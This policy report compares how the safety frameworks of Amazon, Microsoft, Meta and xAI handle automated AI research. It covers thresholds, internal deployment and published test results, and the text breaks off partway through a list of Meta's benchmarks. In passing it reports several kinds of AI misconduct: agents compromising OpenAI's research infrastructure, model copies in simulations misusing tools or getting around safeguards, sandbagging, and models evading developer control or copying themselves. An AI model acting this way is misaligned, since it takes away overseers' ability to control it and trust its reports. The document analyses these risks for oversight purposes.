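# How the safety frameworks of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI treat automated AI research

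## What did the companies promise at Seoul, and why single out automated AI research?

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to those risks. The company usually picks a few risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a threshold for each, which is the level of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards. These include training a model to refuse certain requests, restricting who can use it, and protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) from theft.

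Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, each published its first safety framework in February 2025. The companies differ most on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to make new AI models. They usually call this "AI R&D" in their frameworks. All four frameworks stem from a promise the companies made in Seoul nine months earlier.

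### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK government last added names to its official list on 7 February 2025.

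Each signatory promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserves in full the eight numbered paragraphs that set out what the framework had to contain. The company would assess a model's risks before deployment (making it available to users) and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and monitor how close its models came to them. It would describe its safeguards, including security for the weights of unreleased models. Other paragraphs covered staff and resources, public reporting, and the role of governments, academics and other outsiders in checking the company's work.

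The fourth paragraph contains the strongest promise. When a model's risk reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can do this.

Each company also largely enforces its own promise. It writes the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may define the threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Signatories may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety,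 welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

The signatories did not list the severe risks they had in mind anywhere in the eight paragraphs. The governments came closer at the end of the summit, when 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. The UK government's examples were help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability of AI to evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. Its examples did not include automated AI research. A company could therefore keep its Seoul commitments without mentioning the subject, so anything Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI wrote about it was voluntary. Many developers did include it, and METR names it, with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as one of the three dangers that the policies most often cover.

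The French summit took place in Paris in February 2025, which explains the date on all four frameworks. In August 2024, METR found only three such policies to compare. When it updated its comparison in March 2025, there were nine more, and IBM and Samsung had published similar documents.

### What automated AI research is, and two reasons to worry about it

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September post about its own laboratory, divides the work of making a new model into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI can take over some of these phases long before it takes over all of them. METR points out that models already write training data for other models, design reward functions (the rules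 that score a model's behaviour during training) and do general programming. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

The case for treating automated AI research as a danger alongside nerve agents and attacks on power grids rests on what it could lead to, because the research itself doesn't injure anyone directly.

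One reason to single out automated AI research is that it can lead to other dangerous capabilities sooner. Suppose a company tests a model and finds that it gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the same model is very good at training other models, its successor may cross the company's threshold for biological risk much sooner than anyone had planned for. Low scores in every other risk domain are therefore less reassuring when a model can do AI research.

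The other reason is that progress can outrun a company's ability to test and oversee what it builds, since it takes time to design and run evaluations and to build safeguards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, a company that repeats its safety tests every six months would make about as much progress between rounds as used to take eleven months. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but the estimate is shaky because METR had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

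OpenAI reasonably counters that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research, so work on controlling models might speed up along with work on improving them. If safety work kept pace, the second worry would be much weaker. But in the same post, the company concedes that it cannot assume this will happen, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further that weekend and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

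### How much research AI already does

When the companies signed at Seoul, automated AI research was mostly a forecast, but by late 2026 OpenAI was publishing measurements of it. That September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

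OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) tracked the agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to which its researchers delegate work. The agents' estimated success rate without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI reports that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

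The averages hide wide variation between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment. They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

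Researchers' use of AI agents has grown faster than the agents' success. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time is a poor guide to how much useful research the agents produce. Still, a threshold based on AI doing a researcher's work no longer describes a remote possibility. Other companies with weaker models or different habits may be further behind.

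### Why a rule about deployment can miss it

Most of the measures in a safety framework are suited to preventing misuse, where an outsider uses a model to cause harm. For example, a malicious user might use a model to help make a biological weapon. The company can block this at release by training the model to refuse, screening customers, monitoring for suspicious requests or withholding the model.

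Part of the danger from automated AI research is of the same kind. Someone might steal a model's weights, or buy access to the model, and use it to build a dangerous system elsewhere. Ordinary safeguards help against this. But the larger effect comes from the company's own use of the model to build the next one. Its staff want the model to speed up research, so training it to refuse would defeat the purpose.

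The timing is also different, because companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The paper gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If a framework obliges a company to act only before deployment, and deployment means release to outside users, a model can do months of research on its successor before the obligation applies. If the company decides never to release the model, the obligation would never apply.

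Companies use the word "deployment" differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, a later version of its policy, includes "internal deployment" among the kinds of deployment the company plans for. A company's definition therefore determines whether safeguards promised "before deployment" must be in place before its own engineers use a model.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that internal risk is real. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which it trains models. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. A rule that covered only the release of models would not have required either step.

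On 7 August OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Frameworks generally attach their safeguards to a particular model that has crossed a threshold. If researchers can move to the next-best model, restricting one model may do little to slow research overall.

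### SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

The frameworks have had legal backing since 2025, and two legal instruments in particular led to the 2026 revisions. One is California's SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies in full to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks these rules, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a civil penalty. The law thus makes the voluntary Seoul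 promise enforceable in California, though each company still sets its own thresholds.

SB 53 partly closes the gap between deployment and internal use. The statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. But the framework must also describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The company sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

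SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not mention automated AI research, so a company that speeds up its own research has to address this under SB 53 only so far as the research might lead to one of these.

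The other instrument is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety provisions must consider: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each, the signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

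The Code covers automated AI research under loss of control. Appendix 1.4, which METR reproduces, defines that risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the risk's possible sources. The Code does not make automated AI research a fifth systemic risk with its own tiers.

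That placement addresses the worry about oversight better than the worry about speed. A company's staff could stay in control of their automated researchers and, with their help, build a model that can design weapons years earlier than they otherwise would have. Since no one would have lost control, the company would assess the danger under CBRN weapons, once the new model existed to test.

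## Which of the four frameworks set a threshold for automated AI research, and where is it?

Amazon and Microsoft have had a threshold for automated AI research since February 2025, and Meta added one in April 2026. xAI has never set one. Amazon's threshold is by far the highest of the three, since a model reaches it only by replacing human researchers entirely. Microsoft and Meta set theirs at models that can do several days of general work, or the typical tasks of a senior engineer.

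### Amazon's single threshold

Amazon treats automated AI research as a separate risk domain, alongside CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations, and sets one "Critical Capability Threshold" for each domain. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it is capable of "replacing human researchers and fully automating the research, development, and deployment" of new models that would pose a severe risk. Amazon's examples are models that speed up the development of enhanced CBRN weapons or cyberattack methods.

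Amazon expects automated AI research to help with global problems, but worries that it could also speed the arrival of models that are dangerous in other domains. It doesn't mention the risk that testing and oversight could fall behind.

Amazon's threshold for automated AI research is very high. Read literally, it excludes a system that designs and trains new models but leaves people to release them, because that system has not automated deployment. Amazon also sets no lower level to show that a model is getting close. A model crosses Amazon's other two thresholds by giving "material uplift", meaning substantial help beyond what other tools and public research offer, to a non-expert who wants a CBRN weapon or to a moderately skilled hacker. If Amazon measured AI research the same way, a model that let ten researchers do the work of thirty would probably count, but under the actual wording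 it doesn't as long as those researchers are still needed.

Amazon's choice of full replacement as the threshold is defensible. Models already routinely give some help with AI research, so a threshold of "substantial help" might catch nearly every good coding model, and full replacement is at least easy to recognise. But most of the speed-up could come well before AI takes over the last human task, and Amazon's threshold would not be met until then.

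Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. It appears not to have published a revised version since February 2025.

### Microsoft's four levels of autonomy

Microsoft places AI research inside a broader capability called "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) divides it into four levels:

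- Low: the model can do a few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person under an hour.
- Medium: it can do harder tasks, including software work worth a few hours of a person's time, but someone has to step in when errors become complex or the operating environment changes.
- High: it can do a range of general tasks that would take a person several days and correct complex errors itself, or it can do "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans".
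- Critical: it can carry out the whole process of AI research without people, "at a fraction of human labor costs", and so greatly accelerates that research.

Microsoft's framework mentions AI research only at its Critical level, which resembles Amazon's threshold. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft does not require the resulting models to be dangerous, but it does require the automation to be cheap, so a system that did all the research at the same cost as human researchers would not strictly qualify. The threshold with practical consequences is lower, between Medium and High, because Microsoft requires further review and safeguards from High upwards. A model can reach High on coding alone, which is a good part of a research engineer's job.

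Microsoft calls these thresholds qualitative and argues that it needs the flexibility while evaluation methods are still immature. However, this makes some models hard to place. A task that takes one full day falls between Medium's few hours and High's several days. Microsoft also gives no success rate, so a model that finished only a third of its three-day tasks could arguably be Medium or High.

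Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the wording of all four levels. Microsoft added loss of control as a capability to track, but set no levels for it and wrote that it was still researching how to evaluate the risk. It kept AI research under advanced autonomy.

The larger change was to which models Microsoft screens. In 2025 it screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, plus any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Since 2026 it has screened models that count as frontier models under laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model, its own or another developer's, that it fine-tunes (trains further) using more than a third of the computing operations that went into the base model. If it doesn't know another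 developer's figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations. Light fine-tuning would therefore not bring a licensed model into scope, even if Microsoft's engineers relied on that model for their research.

Microsoft first runs general benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) on in-scope models, covering abilities such as planning, tool use and advanced software engineering. Only a model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" goes on to the deeper assessment that assigns an autonomy level. In 2025 Microsoft defined those capabilities as performance significantly beyond the existing best in one ability, or better than the existing best in most of them. This requirement rose as competing models improved, while the autonomy levels stayed fixed, so a model able to do several days' work could have missed the deeper assessment because rival models were just as good. The 2026 text keeps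 the phrase but drops the definition, so it is now unclear how good a model has to be to receive the deeper assessment.

### Meta's change of mind

Meta (2025) covered two domains in its first framework, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It included only risks that met four criteria. The risk had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to the harm and simulate part of that path. It had to be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible effects. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools and resources. And it had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it.

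Meta did not explain why automated AI research was missing, but it wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "theoretical risks from particular capabilities". Faster research also fits the last criterion badly, since it harms nobody at the moment it happens and a company could in principle slow down again. The 2025 text mentions automated AI research once, in a list of abilities that Meta takes into account when preparing a model for testing. Meta includes it because someone might use it to make the model more capable. Meta treated it as a complication in testing for cyber and biological risks and set no threshold for it.

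Meta published the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. It keeps the four criteria almost unchanged but counts a new kind of outcome. Under loss of control, Meta now looks for the failure of the means by which people keep control of AI, rather than trying to list the eventual harms, many of which it thinks nobody can foresee. It assumes that catastrophe would follow sooner or later if those means failed. One such failure is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. Automated AI research could cause this by speeding up development so much that new capabilities appeared "faster than the organization's evaluation processes" could handle, a concern about oversight that Amazon leaves out.

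Meta tests for automated AI research in two stages. The first is a checkpoint that a model meets if it can "autonomously and consistently" complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with them two hours or more. Meta rates a model that meets none of the loss-of-control checkpoints "moderate or lower" for that domain. If a model meets this one, Meta moves to the second stage and examines whether it can do research tasks typical of "a senior research engineer improving AI capabilities at Meta". Evidence that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" can also count at this stage, even if the model can't do the engineer's tasks.

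If Meta concludes in the second stage that the model would substantially contribute to the loss of Meta's ability to evaluate safety, it carries out further analysis to choose between a "high" and a "critical" rating. This analysis includes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. "Substantially contribute" means being a material factor. This standard is easier to meet than the one from 2025, when a model had to be essential to a threat, or "uniquely enable" it, to reach the critical level.

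The checkpoint is low enough to be useful as an early warning, but "consistently" is vague. At the equivalent stage for cyberattacks, Meta specifies a 75% success rate on simple challenges when the model has ten attempts at each. It rates a model that reaches this figure "high" until the harder tests are finished. For AI research, Meta gives neither a success rate nor a provisional rating.

### How Meta would recognise acceleration

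Meta defines acceleration by how quickly models saturate new benchmarks in several domains, such as mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge and agentic tasks. Saturating a benchmark roughly means scoring so high that it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. In each domain, models must saturate at least two of the newest benchmarks, each within six months of its publication. Those benchmarks must have been released no more than 18 months apart.

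For example, suppose researchers publish a mathematics benchmark on 1 February 2027 and a Meta model saturates it four months later, on 1 June. A second mathematics benchmark is published on 1 March 2028, and Meta's next model saturates it five months later, on 1 August. The two benchmarks are published 13 months apart, so mathematics passes.

In agentic tasks, one benchmark appears on 1 April 2027 and is beaten by 1 September, five months later. Another appears on 1 June 2028 and is not beaten until 1 February 2029, eight months later. Agentic tasks therefore do not meet the test, and because only one domain does, Meta would not find a substantial acceleration. If the second benchmark had been beaten by 1 December 2028, both domains would have met the test. Meta asks for "multiple" domains without giving a number, so two may be enough.

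This example counts successive models together, although Meta refers to "the model" in the singular. A model that Meta was testing before release could meet the six-month condition only on benchmarks less than six months old, so the 18-month period makes more sense if earlier models count too.

The definition has an advantage over a test of whether AI can replace a researcher, because it can detect a speed-up however people and models divide the work. But it is a rough measure. Models may saturate benchmarks quickly because the company bought more computing power or because the benchmarks were easy, and a real acceleration could go unnoticed if new benchmarks are much harder. The definition can also be slow to show a speed-up. In the version of the example where both domains pass, the finding comes 22 months after the first benchmark was published. Meta's test on the work of a senior engineer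 could give a much earlier answer, provided the chosen tasks are realistic.

### xAI's omission and its reasons

None of the four published versions of xAI's framework sets a threshold for automated AI research. In its February 2025 draft, xAI addressed malicious use and loss of control, and admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". It mentioned AI research only in a list of information it might publish, which included the percentage of code or pull requests (proposed code changes) at xAI generated by its AI model, Grok, "or other potential metrics related to AI research and development automation". xAI set no limit on this percentage and did not commit to publishing it.

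xAI had planned to update the draft within three months, but the next version is dated 20 August 2025. In that version, xAI (2025) kept the item on code and first argued that exact loss-of-control scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", an argument it has used ever since. xAI (2025) repeated the item and the argument in the version of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with SB 53.

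The current version took effect on 30 June 2026. By July the company was using the name SpaceXAI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though the framework still uses the old name. xAI (2026) now names four risk domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control in nearly the same words as the EU Code of Practice but, unlike the Code, does not list automated AI research among the possible sources of that risk. It no longer includes the item on how much of the company's code its models write, or the requirement in the two previous versions that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. It refers to "risk tiers" for each domain but does not publish them.

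xAI gives two main reasons for treating loss of control as it does. One is the difficulty of prediction, since it cannot say how probable a particular scenario is or exactly how it would unfold. The other is that many scenarios depend on abilities it already tracks. A superintelligent system that escaped its developers would need hacking skills to copy itself across servers or prevent a shutdown, and xAI tests for those skills under malicious use. It also measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), which it thinks "hypothetically might exacerbate" the risk.

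The second reason is partly persuasive. If every disaster requires an ability that a company can measure, the company doesn't need to predict how a model would cause one. But this applies only to scenarios in which a model escapes. A model could help xAI's own engineers build its successor without any hacking skill or tendency to deceive, because the company would be asking for the help. Automated AI research is also easier to specify than an escape, and xAI had identified a way to measure part of it in February 2025.

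Meta faces the same difficulty and calls its understanding of loss-of-control threats "nascent". It responded by testing for the failure of specific controls without first settling how the disaster would happen. xAI could do something similar while still considering the worst scenarios speculative.

### Placing a model that does most of a research engineer's work

Suppose each of the four companies trains the same model. It can build datasets, write and debug training code, run experiments and analyse the results. It reliably finishes jobs that would take a skilled engineer three days and recovers from most complicated errors. But people still choose which ideas to pursue and decide when to release a new model. They also take over perhaps one job in five, usually when the results are ambiguous.

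| Company and latest version | Nearest threshold | Where the model falls |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Full replacement of human researchers | Below the threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | High: several days of general work, or most expert coding | High, but not Critical |
| Meta, April 2026 | Typical tasks of a senior research engineer | Past the checkpoint, then probably high |
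| xAI, June 2026 | None for AI research | No level to assign |

Amazon's case is the clearest because people still do some of the research, so a model would not meet the threshold even if it doubled the pace of Amazon's work.

Microsoft would have to rate the model High if it judged that the model met either half of the definition. Three-day jobs count as several days of work, so the model would meet one half if it can do general tasks as well as engineering. If it can't, its coding might still meet the other half, but Microsoft would have to decide whether about four jobs in five is "the vast majority".

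Meta's rating is harder to predict. The model easily clears the two-hour checkpoint. It would do well at the second stage if Meta tested it on running experiments, but worse if Meta counted choosing which experiments to run as part of a senior engineer's typical work. Meta would then have to judge whether the model could speed up development enough to overwhelm Meta's evaluators. That depends partly on how many evaluators Meta has and how fast they work, so the same model could be riskier at a company with a small testing team.

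The model's ability to do AI research would not trigger any action under xAI's framework. The company would test the model's hacking skills and honesty, and if both results were acceptable, it could treat the model like any other. xAI can also identify further risks in a particular model, so it could choose to examine this one more closely.

A small change to the model would alter some of these answers. If it needed a person's help whenever an error became complicated, and its coding fell short of expert level, Microsoft's rating would drop to Medium, and Meta might find that it no longer worked "autonomously and consistently". The model would have to improve a great deal to cross Amazon's threshold, because it would also have to choose the ideas, do the remaining fifth of the jobs and release the finished models.

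## What do the companies promise if a model crosses the threshold, and what have their tests found?

At Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not reduce enough. Amazon's framework includes only the promise about deployment. Microsoft, Meta and xAI also put conditions on development, though each has considerable freedom to decide when those conditions apply. Amazon and Meta have published tests of how well their models do AI research, and both concluded that the models fell short of the threshold.

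| Company | Required response | Who decides | Covers development? | Covers internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No deployment until safeguards work | Senior leadership | No | Not explicitly |
| Microsoft | Lower the risk to low or medium, or pause | Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Meta | Lower the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, at the critical level | Yes |
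| xAI | Proceed only if risks are "acceptable" | Not named | Yes | Yes, but with no threshold for AI research |

### Amazon's safeguards and its own researchers

Amazon first tests a model's maximum capabilities. If the model reaches a threshold, the testing team reports this to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president for the team that built the model. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment. They then review a second round of tests, with the safeguards in place, before deciding whether to launch.

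Amazon designs its safety measures to prevent "elicitation" of the capability after deployment, which means stopping users from getting the model to use it. It removes hazardous material from training data, trains the model to behave safely, and filters both requests and answers. Separate security measures protect the weights and filters from intruders.

These measures are better suited to weapons risks than to automated AI research. Few customers have a legitimate reason to ask for a nerve agent recipe, so Amazon can block the request. But a request to speed up a training script looks much the same whether it comes from a student or someone building a dangerous model, and many paying customers want that help.

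Use by Amazon's own staff is a bigger problem. If a model crossed the threshold in January, Amazon could spend until August building filters for customers while letting the model design and train its successor. The framework would delay the first model's release but wouldn't restrict that work. Amazon evaluates models during training, so it would test the successor too. But even if the successor could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, the framework would again require only tighter security and a delayed release.

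Amazon doesn't define "deploy" and sometimes leaves out the word "publicly", so one could read the promise as covering internal use. But under that reading, the safeguards would have to stop Amazon's researchers from using the ability they wanted. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon again described its strategy as evaluating models before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.

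### Microsoft's promise to pause

Under Microsoft's framework, a model that scores High or Critical needs safeguards before deployment, and Microsoft must then test it again to confirm that its rating has fallen to Medium or Low. If Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough, it will "pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. The officers who approve a launch also receive a written case that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

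It is hard to see how safeguards could lower a High rating on autonomy. Refusal training can stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen, which lowers the risk while leaving the model useful for other things. But customers pay for the same abilities that lead to a High rating on autonomy, so Microsoft would have to make the model less useful to them to lower the rating. Taken literally, the framework would keep Microsoft from releasing a first-rate coding agent of its own.

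Microsoft has a way to avoid this, because its assessment can take account of protections in the surrounding product and of how much the model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. If a downloadable model already completes three-day tasks, Microsoft could argue that its own adds little risk. That is a fair argument about misuse, since a criminal would use the downloadable model instead. It is weaker for automated AI research, because each additional laboratory that automates its work can add to the overall pace of AI progress.

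Microsoft also leaves internal use unclear. It screens models during and after training and at least every six months, so it may discover a High rating early. But it requires the extra safeguards "prior to deployment" and doesn't say whether use by its own engineers counts as deployment. Only core research, safety and security teams can access the weights of the most capable High models. This helps against theft, but core researchers are the people most likely to use a model to build the next one. The framework also doesn't specify whether Microsoft could keep using a paused model to develop a different one.

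Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification and information about the relevant evaluations, minus dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

### Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta's change log for April 2026 lists one change that tightens the framework and another that loosens Meta's response when a model reaches a high or critical risk level. At the critical level, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and at the high level, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now continue developing a model rated critical if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

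Meta still has to stop if the safeguards fail. But its table of risk levels allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it doesn't define. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, it doesn't attach that condition to protecting high-risk models.

Meta tightened the main standard for reaching those levels by changing "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute". If three companies each had a model that could automate half of a laboratory's research, Meta could have said under the old standard that none of them was unique, but all three could meet the new one. Half of the critical definition, covering deployment risks that Meta can't mitigate, still uses "uniquely enable". The lower standard, "substantially contribute", applies to continued development,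 where automated AI research matters most.

More models can therefore reach the upper levels, but the consequences of reaching them are milder. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new framework "more rigorous", which is true of the risks it covers and the standard for contributing to them, but not of the response at the critical level. Meta did not weaken any earlier commitment on automated AI research, because it added the subject in the same revision that removed "Stop".

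Meta is clearer than Amazon or Microsoft about internal use, which it counts as a kind of deployment. It thinks loss of control may be about as likely in internal use as in any other kind of deployment. On a strict reading of its framework, Meta's engineers couldn't use a high-risk model until its safeguards worked. But Meta adds that some requirements don't apply to every kind of deployment, and it doesn't fully specify which ones apply to internal use.

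Meta also promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It will report sooner if relevant capabilities rise at an unprecedented speed. These reports could alert a government to a sudden acceleration in research, but the public won't necessarily see them, and submitting one doesn't oblige Meta to slow down.

### What xAI could accept

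xAI's promise is the broadest on paper. The company will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. That could stop a training run or keep a model from xAI's own engineers. But xAI doesn't name the person who decides, and the decision rests on unpublished risk tiers and an overall judgment of the evidence.

Without a threshold for automated AI research, xAI could call almost any amount of it "acceptable". Suppose Grok took over most of the engineering at xAI and cut the time between new models from eight months to three. If Grok still refused to help with weapons and cyberattacks, didn't manipulate people and obeyed its operators, xAI could accept the risk in all four of its domains and continue, even if its testers could no longer keep up.

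Under its framework, xAI may run new tests if integrating a model into its own systems materially increases risk. For this to cover automated AI research, xAI would first have to decide that faster research is a risk. Its suggested responses to an unacceptable risk are further assessment and limits on which customers get which features, and those limits wouldn't affect its own researchers. xAI promises to document the results of its assessments but makes no general promise to publish them.

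### What Amazon's tests found

Amazon's first published test of this kind was on Nova Premier, then its most capable multimodal model. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. The model gets some partly written code, a limited computing budget and a goal, and then works alone.

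In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a language model with deliberately corrupted embeddings, the numbers that represent each word or word fragment. It worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, but submitted a version that crashed. In another task, it had to rebuild a text-predicting model using only a short list of permitted operations. It eventually got the model running, but the prediction error was about the same as the starting model's.

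RE-Bench is designed to compare AI agents with human experts. Krishna and colleagues describe Nova Premier's work in words but report no overall score or human result, so readers can't tell how far the model was behind an engineer.

METR examined full transcripts for six tasks and rescored the submissions by hand. It found that every solution either didn't work or performed much worse than the reference solution. METR concluded that Nova Premier hadn't crossed Amazon's threshold, and that better prompts or modest extra training probably wouldn't change this.

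Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a complex research goal. Other AI models judged whether the copies misused tools or got around safeguards, and flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's copies, against 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. The increase is worth watching, but the simulations mainly measured how safely the models behaved, not whether they could replace researchers. Amazon's filters were running during the simulations, and METR recommended repeating some with the filters off to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

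Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported on a newer model and the same kinds of task. Nova 2.0 Lite failed the repair task because it copied numbers from a smaller model without checking that the dimensions matched. It used trial and error to find a valid way to speed up a training script. On the restricted text-predicting model, it tried several designs but overlooked the need to train them. Amazon again published no RE-Bench scores.

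METR agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR an upper limit on the delay between internal use and public deployment. This is useful because a test just before release is less informative about risk if staff have already used the model for months. Krishna and colleagues promise reports on other Nova models as they become generally available, which would leave out any model that Amazon used only internally.

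Both negative results are convincing, because a model that fails at well-defined engineering jobs can't replace a whole research staff. The tests would be much less useful for a strong model, because even a perfect RE-Bench score wouldn't show that it could choose research directions or release a finished system. Without scores, the tests also show little about how quickly Amazon's models are improving.

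### What Meta's tests found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives actual scores and compares them with cut-offs. Muse Spark is the model behind the company's assistant, Meta AI. Meta's three main tests of AI research ability were:

- SWE-Bench Verified, hard subset: software problems that would take a person more than an hour.
- MLE-Bench: 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The score is the share in which the model does well enough against the human entrants to earn a medal. In small competitions, the top 40% qualify for at least bronze.
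- AIRS-Bench: 20 tasks from recent research papers, with no starting code. The model has to come up with ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. A score of 1 matches the best published human result, and 0 is the worst solution that works.

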